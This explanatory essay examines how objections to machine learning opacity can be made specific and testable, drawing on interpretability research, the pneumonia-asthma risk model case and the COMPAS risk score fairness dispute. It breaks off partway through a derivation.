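# What makes an objection to a machine learning model's opacity specific and testable

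## What opacity means and what makes a claim about it testable

Machine learning is a way of making software in which a computer adjusts a mathematical function until it fits a set of examples, instead of a programmer writing the rules by hand. The resulting function is called a model. Banks use models to score loan applications, hospitals use them to estimate a patient's risk, and chatbots run on language models, which produce text. Many of these models have so many adjustable parts that a person who inspects them cannot see how they produced an answer. People usually call such a model a "black box" and complain that nobody knows why it produced a particular answer.

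Suppose a bank's model turns down a loan application and the applicant complains that the model is opaque. She may mean that the bank knows how the model works and will not tell her, that the bank has published the formula but she cannot read it, or that even the bank's own engineers, who can see every number in the model, could not give her a reason. She may instead want to know why people with her record tend to default, which is a question about the world rather than the model. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, warns against confusing the two, since an "explanation" in this field concerns how a model works. Publishing the formula would answer a charge of secrecy, and some teaching would help a reader who cannot follow it, but neither would help the engineers, who already have the formula and understand every line.

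### How a model arrives at an answer

Most of the models in dispute come from supervised learning. The developer collects examples that each pair an input (the figures on a loan form, the pixels of a CT scan) with a label, the answer the developer wants ("repaid", "tumour"). A training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside it, until its outputs come close to the labels. Training favours any pattern that links inputs to labels, whether or not it reflects the reason they go together. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2018) gives an invented example in which the only orange objects in a set of photographs are basketballs. An image classifier could learn to label everything orange a basketball, and it would score well on new photographs of the same sort.

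A neural network is a model made of many small units, called neurons. In the perceptron of 1958, an early and very simple network, the output neuron multiplies each input x₁ to xₙ by a weight and gives 1 if the sum w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise. Modern networks stack many layers of such units and use more varied rules for the output. A network's internal activity is the set of values its neurons take while it processes one input. Anyone who has the weights can record all of this activity, yet even engineers who do so may be unable to explain why the network gave a particular output.

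### Opaque to whom, and in what respect?

Rudin defines a black box as a function that is either too complicated for any human to comprehend or proprietary. A model can be both, or only one. The philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo noticed that this difference affects what one should recommend. Rudin opens her case for interpretable models with a list of harms, including people wrongly denied parole and pollution models that rated dirty air as safe. In *The AI/ML Wars*, Mayo (2022) suspected that many of those models were black boxes because they were proprietary, and asked how switching to simpler models would then help. The question is fair, since a company can keep a simple model secret too. Rudin herself lists the profit from secrecy as an obstacle, one she thinks only policy can remove.

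Opacity here means that a given person cannot find out how or why a model produces its outputs, because it is secret or too complex. This excludes lack of training, because an untrained reader can ask someone who has the training. Greif points out in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency* that writers use "opacity" sometimes for a property of an AI system and sometimes for the situation of people trying to learn about it. The philosopher Paul Humphreys took the second view in 2009, defining a process as opaque to a particular person at a particular time if that person does not then know everything about the process that bears on the result. On his account, a model can be opaque to a patient and clear to its developer, or opaque to everyone this year and to fewer people next year, so the definition should refer to a given person.

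*Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (Creel, 2020) examines only the opacity that troubles skilled people with full access, leaving aside secrecy and untrained users. Its opening example is the Large Hadron Collider, where physicists must discard all but about 100 of the 600 million particle collisions detected each second. When colleagues considered using deep neural networks for the sorting, some physicists called the change a nightmare because they could no longer check why the software had kept one collision and discarded another. Jenna Burrell (2016), whom Creel quotes, attributed this kind of opacity to a mismatch between optimisation over very many dimensions and the scale on which people reason.

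Creel then distinguishes three kinds of knowledge that such an expert may lack. Functional transparency is knowledge of the rule by which a system turns inputs into outputs. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out that rule. Run transparency is knowledge of what happened on one occasion, with particular hardware and data. She argues that a person can have any one of these without the others. In one of her examples, cosmic rays flip bits in the computer of a balloon-borne telescope and corrupt its measurements, which reading the code would not reveal. In another, cosmologists on the Dark Energy Survey implemented the same calculation in two standard software packages, compared the results, and found coding errors that users of the packages had missed.

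Neural networks are an odd case in this scheme. An engineer can know how a small network was trained and trace its response to an image neuron by neuron, yet not know the rule that training produced, including why the network classified the image as a dog and how much each neuron contributed. The objection "nobody knows why" is therefore much more useful if we specify who doesn't know what. Engineers who cannot state the rule a trained model follows need further research, whereas an applicant who cannot find out which income figure the bank entered for her needs only a printout.

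### Interpretable models and post-hoc explanations

Developers can respond to complexity in two broad ways. They can build an interpretable model, whose form they restrict so that a person can read how it reaches its outputs. The simplest kind is a list of three or four if-then rules. Alternatively, they can keep the complex model and add a post-hoc explanation, an account of its behaviour that a separate method produces after training.

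LIME, a method that Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin published in 2016, shows how the post-hoc approach works. To explain a single decision, it queries the model about similar inputs, without inspecting the model's internals, and fits a weighted sum to the outputs. For a diagnostic model, the result might be a short list of factors in a diagnosis of flu, such as sneezing, headache and the absence of fatigue. A doctor can read this list but, as Creel notes, the model never computes that weighted sum in reaching the diagnosis.

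Rudin thinks this disqualifies the method for high-stakes decisions. She argues that an explanation that matched the model completely would be the model, so nobody would need the original. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%, and the user cannot tell which cases those are. Even full agreement on outputs would not be enough, because two functions can give the same answers from different inputs if those inputs are correlated. She prefers to call such explanations "summaries of predictions". Creel, by contrast, thinks LIME increases functional transparency for the single decision it explains, and notes that it can expose odd correlations, such as a toe injury that counts towards a prediction of myopia.

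Rudin's argument proves less than its wording suggests, because a statement about a model can be true without being complete. For example, "raising the income figure never lowers the score" may be exactly true and still leave most of the model undescribed. Her point about inputs is harder to answer. It calls for measuring faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation reflects what actually produced the output. Researchers have often trusted explanations without measuring this, and have been misled by saliency maps, which are images meant to mark the parts of an input that mattered most.

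Rudin argues that, contrary to a common assumption, interpretable models need not be less accurate on tabular data with meaningful columns. She cites her work on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid. The performance of different algorithms varied by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, but being able to interpret the results let her team correct the data and improve performance considerably. This evidence comes from one project, reported by someone with a stake in the answer. Rudin also concedes that deep networks have major advantages in computer vision, although she thinks some interpretability is possible there without losing accuracy.

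Both disputes stem from the ambiguity of the word "interpretability." Lipton reviewed the research literature and found that authors wanted interpretability for quite different purposes. Some wanted grounds for trust, while others wanted to find causes, know whether a model would keep working when conditions changed, give a human decision-maker useful information, or check that the model's decisions were fair. Meeting one of these purposes does not necessarily meet the others. If trust only means confidence that the model performs well, accuracy figures can supply it without interpretability. But those figures give little assurance about fairness and cannot establish a cause.

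Lipton found that researchers also meant different things by a transparent model. Some meant that a person can work through it from input to output in reasonable time, some that each of its parts has an intuitive meaning, and some that its training procedure comes with mathematical guarantees. Linear models, which multiply each input by a weight and add up the results, have a reputation for being interpretable in all three senses. But nobody can work through one with several thousand inputs in reasonable time. The weights can also mislead, because the weight that links vaccination to flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also has inputs for old age, infancy or weak immunity. Lipton concluded that anyone who asserts that a model is interpretable should specify a definition, and that anyone who offers a post-hoc explanation should state its objective and show that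 the explanation meets it. A critic who asserts that a model is *not* interpretable should also specify a definition.

### What a test needs

A diffuse objection to opacity, such as "The model is a black box and I don't trust it," does not specify a fault, a quantity or a result that would count against it. A testable objection is a claim about a model or its explanation that specifies what people should observe if it is true and what would refute it. Turning a diffuse objection into a testable one takes four ideas, all of them older than machine learning.

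A claim is falsifiable if an observation or experiment could in principle show it false. "The bank's model uses the applicant's postcode" is falsifiable because someone could change the postcode on a thousand applications and find that no score changes. In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) take this requirement from Karl Popper and argue that research on neural networks too often ignores it. They say this is partly because striking pictures give people a feeling of understanding that may be unfounded.

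A baseline is what a result is compared against. A model that is right about 95% of loans looks less impressive if 95% of borrowers repay, since a rule that always predicts "repaid" would do as well. In *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024) propose an untrained network as the minimum baseline for claims about a network's inner workings. If a researcher's prediction also holds for the untrained network, confirming it reveals nothing about what the trained network learned.

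An intervention is a deliberate change to an input, a training label or an internal part of the model, made to see how the output changes. The postcode swap is an intervention on an input. Leavitt and Morcos commend an example of intervention on internal parts, in which Bau and colleagues found groups of neurons in an image-generating network that controlled whether windows or people appeared in the picture. Showing only that those neurons were active whenever the picture contained a window would not have established that they caused the window to appear.

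A severe test of a claim is one that would probably have shown the claim to be false if it were false. An audit that looks for sex discrimination by comparing a model's overall accuracy on two dates is not severe, because it would return the same result whether or not the model discriminated. Mayo, who developed the idea for statistics, applies it to explanations by arguing that if a method had no chance of finding bias in a model, the claim that the model is unbiased has not passed a severe test. Vilas and colleagues similarly call on researchers to ask how likely their methods are to reveal that a supposed mechanism is absent when it *is* absent. One way to find out is to try the method on a system whose design is already known.

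For example, a language model completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris", and researchers had located information of this kind in certain middle layers. Hase and colleagues tested whether altering those layers would be an effective way to rewrite the fact, and they did not find the expected link between location and successful editing. The claim about location may still be right, but the account of what those layers do was wrong or incomplete, and it took a prediction that could fail to show this.

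### One hypothesis in four versions

Leavitt and Morcos rewrite one hypothesis three times to show how a vague claim can be made open to a severe test. The hypothesis concerns feature-selective neurons, which respond strongly to one feature of the input, such as curves, and weakly to everything else. Researchers had found neurons that seemed to respond to cat faces or to the sentiment of a text, which could suggest that the network builds its answers from such neurons.

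The very weak version is "Feature-selective neurons are the foundation of DNN function," where a DNN is a deep neural network, one with many layers. No experiment can test this because nobody has said what would count as these neurons not being the foundation, so two people could agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether the claim is true.

The weak version of the hypothesis is that if feature selectivity is important, researchers should find feature-selective neurons. This version adds a prediction that could fail, but the prediction is a poor one. Some neurons will look selective by chance, and the hypothesis gives no baseline for how many. Selective neurons might also exist for reasons unrelated to the network's performance.

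The average version replaces "important" with a causal claim that an experiment can test. If selectivity is *necessary* for the network to reach its best accuracy on test data, then ablating selective neurons one at a time (setting their activity to zero) should lower that accuracy. This version specifies an intervention, a quantity to measure and the direction in which that quantity should change.

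The strong version makes a more precise prediction and adds a rival hypothesis. Ablating neurons that respond to curves should lower accuracy on images that contain curves, such as round objects, and the drop should be larger for more selective neurons. Under the rival hypothesis, the network stores "curve" as a pattern across many neurons. If the activity of a layer is a list of numbers **a**, and the pattern is a direction **v** of length 1 in the same space, then deleting the pattern means replacing **a** with **a** − (**a**·**v**)**v**. This removes the part of the activity that lies along **v** and leaves the rest. Ablating one neuron is the special case in which **v** has a single non-zero entry. If the rival hypothesis is right, deleting the pattern should lower accuracy more than ablating any single neuron does, so the two hypotheses predict different results from the same pair of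 experiments.

Even this version has gaps. Leavitt and Morcos say that it separates whether selectivity is necessary from whether it is sufficient, but earlier in the same paper they explain why ablation cannot settle either question. A network trained with a neuron may perform worse when that neuron is removed, even though it could have learned to work without it. The comparison also needs another baseline, because deleting a pattern may remove more activity than silencing one neuron. A researcher could delete random directions that carry as much activity as the pattern and check whether accuracy falls as far.

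Past experiments show why these details matter. Morcos and colleagues found in 2018 that networks with more selective neurons did no better on new data, and sometimes did worse. Amjad and colleagues ablated many neurons together and concluded that selectivity helps a little. Dalvi and colleagues reported that language networks performed worse after losing neurons selective for linguistic features than after losing others, whereas Donnelly and Roegiest removed the "sentiment neuron" and found that the network still detected sentiment nearly as well. To avoid the limits of ablation, Leavitt and Morcos trained networks under a penalty that discouraged selectivity for particular classes of image. Performance largely held up and in some cases improved. Of these studies, this one gives the best evidence about that kind of selectivity, because the networks could learn another way during training.

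Researchers make this claim about networks in general, but a critic's complaint about one model can be made testable in the same way. The applicant's complaint about her loan is an example, if we suppose she suspects that her postcode affected the decision.

| Version | The complaint | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Very weak | The model's refusals have no proper basis. | Any result that would count against it |
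| Weak | If postcode matters, the model will refuse more people in some areas than in others. | A way to rule out income, which also varies by area |
| Average | If the model relies on postcode, changing only the postcode will change some decisions. | A comparison: how many changes are a lot? |
| Strong | Changing only the postcode will reverse more decisions than changing only the income figure to one typical of the new area. If income is doing the work, the order will be the other way round. | Evidence that the altered applications resemble real ones |

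Some people would hold that the bank owes her a reason whatever the test finds. Rewriting the objection doesn't settle that claim, but it does show what access a critic needs. Swapping postcodes requires only permission to submit applications and see the decisions. Changing the labels and retraining requires the bank's training data, and ablating neurons requires the weights. A bank that keeps its model secret can refuse all three kinds of access. Complexity is much less of an obstacle than secrecy to the postcode test, which works equally well on a network that nobody understands.

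## A pneumonia model that rated asthma patients as low risk

The people who worried about this model had built it, so secrecy played no part in the case. In the mid-1990s, doctors and computer scientists in Pittsburgh planned to train a model to estimate each pneumonia patient's probability of death, so that physicians could admit high-risk patients to the hospital and treat the others at home.

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes an earlier project, which Rich Caruana had worked on, that compared several kinds of model. Neural networks predicted best. The group also tried a program that learns if-then rules, and on one dataset it produced the rule that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma have a lower risk of dying than pneumonia patients in general. Doctors know that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. The group decided against using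 the neural networks on patients and chose logistic regression, a simpler model that adds up weighted inputs and converts the sum into a probability.

The rule accurately described the training data. According to Caruana and colleagues, who give no figures for this, hospitals usually sent asthma patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that fewer of them died. None of the model's inputs recorded what care a patient received, so the model linked asthma itself to the lower death rate. The rule correctly forecast who would die under the usual treatment, but using it to decide who could stay at home would be dangerous, because sending asthma patients home would remove the care that kept their death rate low.

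The group had already stated the assumption that this rule violates. Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995) described the rule learner in *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* and warned that their data covered only hospital patients. Any model trained on those data therefore relied on the assumption that patients who rarely died in hospital would do no worse at home. Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997) repeated the assumption in *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*. Both papers list asthma among the inputs, but neither reports the asthma rule, so the account of its discovery depends on what a participant published two decades later.

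### From a general worry to the sign of one effect

In 1997 Cooper and colleagues called the "black-box nature" of neural networks a weakness. They said it is hard to inspect a trained network to see what it has learned, or to add medical expertise that the data lack. This objection is more precise than most complaints about black boxes, but it is still general because it doesn't identify a fault in the network.

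The asthma rule implies that changing "asthma" from no to yes lowers a patient's predicted risk if the other findings stay the same. This claim is specific because it is about one input and the direction of its effect, and it is false if the predicted risk rises or stays the same. Whether lowering the predicted risk harms patients is a separate question. The group could not test this by sending randomly chosen asthma patients home, so it relied on medical knowledge.

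In a neural network, checking the sign takes an experiment. Caruana and colleagues instead used a type of model in which a person can read the sign from a graph. A generalized additive model (GAM) gives each input its own curve and adds up the results. Their version, called a GA2M, also includes terms for some pairs of inputs. If p is the probability of death, the model is

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

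The left side is the log-odds, the natural logarithm of the probability of dying divided by the probability of surviving. The constant β₀ sets the baseline. Each fⱼ is a curve showing the contribution of one input, such as age, and each fᵢⱼ is a surface showing the extra contribution of a pair of inputs, which a person can view as a heat map. Logistic regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line and there are no pairs. The training procedure first fits the one-variable curves, then ranks all possible pairs by how well they account for the remaining errors and keeps the best few. It also shifts every term to average zero over the training patients, so a positive contribution raises the predicted risk relative to the baseline and a negative one lowers it.

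The following patient and all the numbers are invented. She is 34, has asthma and does not have cancer.

| Part of the model | Her value | Contribution to log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline β₀ | | −2.20 |
| Age | 34 | −0.30 |
| Asthma | yes | −0.30 |
| Respiration rate | normal | −0.20 |
| Cancer | no | −0.10 |
| Age and cancer as a pair | 34, no | −0.10 |
| All other terms | | −1.20 |
| Total | | −4.40 |

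The total converts to a probability of p = 1 / (1 + e^4.40), or about 1.2%. If the hospital sends home anyone whose predicted risk is below 1.5%, this patient goes home. Without the asthma term, her total would be −4.10 and her risk about 1.6%, so the hospital would admit her. A doctor can see from the table that the asthma term made the difference and object to that term specifically.

### What the readable model contained

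Caruana and colleagues trained their GA2M on the same records that Cooper and colleagues had used in 1997. The records covered 14,199 adults treated for pneumonia at 78 American hospitals in 1987 and 1988, about 11% of whom had died. Each record had 46 inputs. The researchers trained the model on 9,847 patients and tested it on the other 4,352. It had 56 terms, one for each input and one for each of ten pairs of inputs, out of 1,035 possible pairs. The asthma term was negative, so asthma lowered the predicted risk, as the rule learner's output had suggested twenty years earlier.

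Other terms also looked suspicious. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain both lowered the predicted risk. Caruana and colleagues suspected the same cause as with asthma, that these patients may get earlier and more aggressive care, but they left the question to further investigation. The heart-rate curve was flat between 40 and 120 beats per minute, which led them to a gap in the data that nobody had been looking for. There were no heart rates in that range because the database had recorded both normal and unmeasured values as zero, and 91% of patients had this value. The age curve also had small jumps at 67 and 86, which might reflect retirement, a change in how doctors treat the very old, or chance.

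The researchers measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen patient who died a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who survived. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. They also tested the method on predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days of discharge, using 195,901 training patients and 3,956 inputs.

| Model | AUC, pneumonia deaths | AUC, 30-day readmission |
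|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Random forest | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| LogitBoost (boosted trees) | 0.849 | 0.784 |
| GAM | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| GA2M | 0.858 | 0.783 |

Random forests and boosted trees combine many decision trees and are hard to read, so by these 2015 figures, choosing a readable model sacrificed almost no accuracy. But the pneumonia test set contained only 451 deaths, and gaps of a few thousandths may well be due to chance. The table also omits the original neural network. Caruana and colleagues report that it beat logistic regression by about 0.02 on these patients, which would put it level with the GA2M or slightly ahead.

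They also report a much wider gap, 0.86 for the network against 0.77 for logistic regression, on another set of pneumonia patients. Those figures come from *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005), whose models predicted severe complications and certain intensive-care admissions as well as deaths. The gap is misleading, because very little accuracy was at stake in the project that people cite as a choice between accuracy and readability. The same logistic regression method had scored 0.83 with fewer training cases, and the researchers suspected that its variable selection had gone wrong on the full set. A model made of 35 if-then rules scored 0.851 against the network's 0.863, a difference that was not statistically significant. In the 1997 comparison, the error rates of all eight models were within one percentage point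 of each other.

### Editing the asthma term

To repair the model, Caruana and colleagues propose that an expert set the asthma term to zero or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk. If the expert changed the invented patient's asthma contribution from −0.30 to +0.30, her total would become −3.80 and her predicted risk about 2.2%. Because every term averages zero over the training patients, removing one doesn't shift the average score. The group could repair the logistic regression model in the same way, by manually changing its asthma weight, which was also negative.

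Someone with a neural network might instead delete the asthma column from the data and train again. This can fail because other inputs carry the same information. Caruana and colleagues note that when a developer adds or removes inputs and retrains, the remaining terms change if they are correlated with the ones that changed. Wheezing is an obvious candidate here, but the pneumonia data contain a more exact substitute. One input is the number of diseases a patient has, which ranges from 0 to 10, and the 1997 list places it directly below ten conditions that include asthma. If the input counts those ten, then

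asthma = number of diseases − (sum of the other nine conditions)

A retrained model could subtract 0.30 for every disease in the count and add 0.30 back for each of the other nine conditions. Its predictions would be the same as if the asthma term were still there, even though no input would be called asthma.

Editing without retraining avoids this because the other terms don't change to compensate for the deleted effect. But if training had already assigned part of the asthma effect to wheezing or to the disease count, that part remains after the edit. A careful editor would also check those terms and any pairwise term that includes asthma.

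Showing that the repair worked is harder. The test patients were treated in the same hospitals as the training patients, so those with asthma presumably received the same intensive care. An edited model should therefore predict their deaths no better than before, and probably slightly worse. Caruana and colleagues report no accuracy figure for an edited model, and a lower figure would not have been evidence against the edit. The data also don't show how far the expert should raise the asthma term, because they include no asthma patients who stayed at home. The case for the repair rests on medical knowledge about what would happen to such patients.

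### What nobody tested

Caruana and colleagues write that if the rule learner had found that asthma lowers risk, "certainly the neural nets had learned it, too." This inference is reasonable because the networks learned from the same kind of records, logistic regression picked up the same pattern, and the GA2M found it again in 2015. But nobody reports having checked a network, although a test like the postcode swap would have been easy. The group could have switched asthma from no to yes for test patients, raised their disease count by one to match, and recorded how often the predicted risk fell. For a baseline, they could have repeated the test on networks trained with the asthma entries shuffled among patients.

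A positive result would have confirmed the specific claim, but the group would still have rejected the network after a negative one. Caruana and colleagues write that the group could have repaired the asthma problem but rejected the network because they could not tell what *other* patterns it contained. As a hypothetical example, pregnant women might also receive aggressive treatment, and a network might then rate them as low risk. The objection covers every pattern nobody has thought of, so no test of a single input could answer it. Reading a model answers it only in part, because somebody still has to notice the bad rule, and the rule-based models in the 1997 study had between 90 and 427 rules each.

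Rejecting the network may also have meant giving up some benefits. In 2005 Cooper and colleagues, with Caruana among them, argued for seeking the most accurate model available. They estimated that following their network's advice could save about $1.5 billion a year in the United States by reducing admissions. The network also flagged 18 patients whom doctors had treated at home, and 3 of them went on to have a dire outcome, a much higher rate than among home patients generally, though the numbers are small. Of the 394 patients the network would have sent home, 132 had been in hospital. The savings estimate assumes that they would have done just as well at home, an assumption the asthma rule had called into question.

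A clinical trial could test that assumption without anyone reading the model. The 1997 paper suggested giving the model's advice to some doctors and not others, then comparing how their patients fared. Some philosophers think medical researchers should judge opaque models this way, as they judge drugs whose mechanism nobody understands. In this case, though, a trial would reveal the harm to asthma patients only after some of them had been harmed, and the average result could hide that harm if other patients benefited.

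Recognizing the error also took medical knowledge. A reader who did not know that asthma is dangerous in pneumonia would have had no reason to question the negative term. For chronic lung disease and chest pain, even the researchers could only say that they were suspicious. *The Allure of Simplicity* (Grote, 2023) generally favours models built to be interpretable, but notes that medical knowledge is incomplete and that it can be hard to tell a causal relationship from a spurious one. It also cites research in which people struggled to spot glitches even in simple, readable models because they had too much information to take in.

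Caruana (2017) said in a keynote talk that even a model with an AUC of 0.95 is unsafe in healthcare unless a human expert can understand and edit it first. The pneumonia case is a good reason to distrust test accuracy, which could not have exposed the asthma problem. It is a weaker reason to insist on a readable model, because a doctor with a list of conditions that should raise risk could have tested each one on the network. But those tests would have missed any fault the list didn't cover, such as the gap in the heart-rate data.

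### Accuracy and readability since 2015

The accuracy a hospital gives up for that advantage depends on the alternatives, which have changed since 2015. *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications* (Doohan, Kook and Burke, 2025), the broadest recent comparison, reviewed 143 papers that had tried both kinds of model on real tabular data, covering 430 datasets. Neither kind was consistently better on the most commonly reported measures. GAMs were particularly competitive on smaller datasets.

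However, *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that gradient-boosted trees, which build many small trees in sequence, generally outperform deep networks on tabular data. A GAM that matches a neural network may therefore still be less accurate than the best black box. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues, 2026) provides a more demanding comparison. It tested a new GA2M against about 30 other methods on a large benchmark of tabular tasks, and the model ranked in the top third. It also compared the model with LightGBM, a leading boosted-tree method, on test data that differed systematically from the training data, and concluded that the additive form has a benefit there. That would matter to a hospital whose patient population changes over time. But the researchers were testing their own model, and its rank doesn't show how much more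 accurate the higher-ranked methods were.

These comparisons depend on the assumption that a GA2M is readable, which Koike (2026) disputes in *BAM*. He argues that current methods often produce surfaces too irregular for a practitioner to check against domain knowledge. His alternative restricts every pair term to a single smooth bump. On six benchmarks, it was about as accurate as standard GAMs and nearly as accurate as GA2Ms, so making the terms simple enough to check seemed to reduce accuracy slightly.

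Recent work supports trying a readable model first for tables like the pneumonia records, but it offers no such support for images or text. Rudin's broader case for readable models draws on similar evidence. The newer models still need someone who would recognize a bad term. *FlagGAM* (2026), which presents an additive model made of readable rules, warns that these rules may reflect bias or quirks of measurement, and that nobody should treat them as diagnostic thresholds until experts in the field have validated them.

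## COMPAS: secrecy, error rates and wrong inputs in a criminal risk score

COMPAS, short for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions, rates how likely a person is to commit another crime. The company that sells it, Northpointe (now equivant), designed it to help corrections departments supervise and treat offenders. Some American courts have since used it when deciding whom to release before trial and how to sentence people. The company treats the formula as a trade secret, so defendants cannot inspect it the way the researchers who worried about the pneumonia networks could inspect their own models and data.

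The news organisation ProPublica reported in 2016 that Northpointe derives its scores from 137 questions, which defendants answer or officials fill in from criminal records. Each score runs from 1 to 10, and Northpointe labels 1 to 4 low risk, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. It calculates separate scores for the risk of any new crime and the risk of violent crime.

The common complaint that COMPAS is a biased black box combines several claims: that the formula is secret, that its mistakes fall more heavily on Black defendants, that it depends on race, that it predicts no better than a simple rule, and that nobody notices when an official enters a wrong answer. Each claim needs different evidence, and one can be true while another is false.

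### The secret formula in State v. Loomis

The objection to secrecy reached the Wisconsin Supreme Court in 2016. As Justice Ann Walsh Bradley (2016) recounts in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis*, prosecutors accused Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. The presentence report included COMPAS scores, which put Loomis at high risk on all three scales. The judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history on supervision and the risk scores, and sentenced him to a total of six years in confinement and five under supervision.

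Loomis argued that the use of COMPAS violated his constitutional right to be sentenced on accurate information. In 1977 the US Supreme Court had found a violation where a judge imposed a death sentence partly because of a report the defence never saw, and a Wisconsin court later extended the principle to lesser sentences. Loomis thought his case was similar because he could see his scores but not how the software weighed the facts behind them.

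Bradley called the comparison imperfect. Loomis and the trial judge had the same COMPAS report, which listed 21 questions about his record with the answers, such as 12 previous arrests. Loomis could correct those answers and argue that other facts showed the scores were wrong. The judge had also said he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS.

The list of answers did not give Loomis what he had asked for. If he had really had 10 arrests, he could have used the list to show that someone had made a mistake, but not to find out whether correcting it would lower his score. His claim that he could not check the calculation was specific, and Northpointe could have refuted it by giving his expert the weights to recompute the score with. The claim implied that the formula should be disclosed, either to defendants or to experts who promise to keep it confidential.

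The court chose warnings instead. Any presentence report with COMPAS scores had to include a written notice covering these points:

- Northpointe has withheld how the software weighs factors and determines scores.
- The scores identify groups of high-risk offenders, not particular high-risk individuals.
- Some studies have raised the question of whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk.
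- The software compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody had yet completed a validation study for Wisconsin.
- Northpointe developed COMPAS for corrections departments, not for sentencing.

The court also barred judges from using the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. A score could not be the deciding factor in whether an offender could live safely under supervision, and judges had to give other reasons that independently supported the sentence.

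These limits reduce the harm a bad score can do, but the notice is a weak remedy for secrecy. A judge who knows that the weights are secret still doesn't know whether a score of 8 is too high or too low. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, wrote that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS was a significant problem. The justices had repeatedly asked both lawyers how it worked and got few answers, yet the court had refused Northpointe's request to file a brief.

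Loomis contended that COMPAS treats being male as a risk factor. The state contended that it scores men and women in the same way and then compares each person with others of the same gender. Anyone with the formula could have settled this quickly, but the court did not have it. The court ruled that the use of gender made the scores more accurate, whichever account was right. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017, according to Wikipedia's *Loomis v. Wisconsin*.

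### Unequal errors in Broward County

Anyone with a list of COMPAS scores and a record of what each person did afterwards can find out which defendants the scores got wrong, without knowing the formula. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how reporters obtained both for Broward County, Florida, which used COMPAS mainly to decide whom to release before trial. Through a public records request, they got the scores of all 18,610 people the county had assessed in 2013 and 2014. They kept the 11,757 assessed before trial and matched them to court and jail records by name and date of birth.

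They counted a person as having reoffended if police arrested that person for a new crime within two years. This followed Northpointe's own guide, which gives two years as the period the score should predict. Traffic tickets and arrests for missing a court date did not count. The reporters treated medium and high scores together as "higher risk" and had enough follow-up data for 7,214 people. Their comparison uses four quantities:

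- The base rate is the share of a group who reoffend.
- The false positive rate is the share of those who do *not* reoffend whom the score had marked as higher risk.
- The false negative rate is the share of those who *do* reoffend whom the score had marked as low risk.
- The positive predictive value is the share of those marked as higher risk who do reoffend.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
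|---|---|---|
| Higher risk, reoffended | 1,369 | 505 |
| Higher risk, did not reoffend | 805 | 349 |
| Low risk, reoffended | 532 | 461 |
| Low risk, did not reoffend | 990 | 1,139 |
| Base rate | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% |

Among people who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have had a higher-risk score. Among people who did reoffend, white defendants were much more likely than Black defendants to have had a low score. Similar rates in the two groups would have refuted the objection. The disparity remained when the reporters counted only high scores as higher risk, with a false positive rate for Black defendants three times that for white defendants.

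In a random sample of 400 cases, ProPublica's reporters found that 3.75% had the wrong criminal record attached. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found a larger error: ProPublica had removed people with less than two years of follow-up only if they had not reoffended. This raised the overall reoffending rate from the correct figure of about 36% to 45%. The mistake inflates the predictive values but has little effect on the two error rates, because each is calculated only among people who reoffended or only among people who did not. The disparity that ProPublica reported therefore remains after the correction.

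Northpointe replied that a higher-risk score meant about the same chance of reoffending whether the defendant was Black or white. ProPublica's own figures support this, at 63% for Black defendants and 59% for white defendants. The criminologists Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp concluded in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses* that ProPublica had used faulty statistics and failed to show racial bias.

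Northpointe's standard is testable too, and COMPAS meets it only approximately. By ProPublica's counts, 35% of Black defendants with low scores reoffended, compared with 29% of white defendants with low scores. The gap between men and women was wider. About 61% of men with high scores reoffended within two years, compared with about 48% of women with high scores, so a high score in Broward County did not mean the same thing for both sexes. Northpointe sold a separate test for women, but the county did not use it.

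### Why equal predictive value forces unequal errors

Northpointe and ProPublica both described the same table correctly. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) showed that their standards conflict whenever the base rates of two groups differ, because of an identity that follows from the definitions.

In a group of N people with base rate p, pN people reoffend and (1 − p)N do not. FPR, FNR and PPV stand for the score's false positive rate, false negative rate and positive predictive value. The score marks a fraction 1 − FNR of those who reoffend as higher risk, which gives pN(1 − FNR) correct warnings. It also marks a fraction FPR of those who do not reoffend as higher risk, which gives (1 − p)N × FPR false alarms.

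The positive predictive value is the share of all warnings that are correct. For every correct warning there are therefore (1 − PPV) / PPV false alarms. Setting this equal to the ratio of the two counts gives

(1 − PPV) / PPV = (1 − p) × FPR / [p × (1 − FNR)]

and solving for the false positive rate gives

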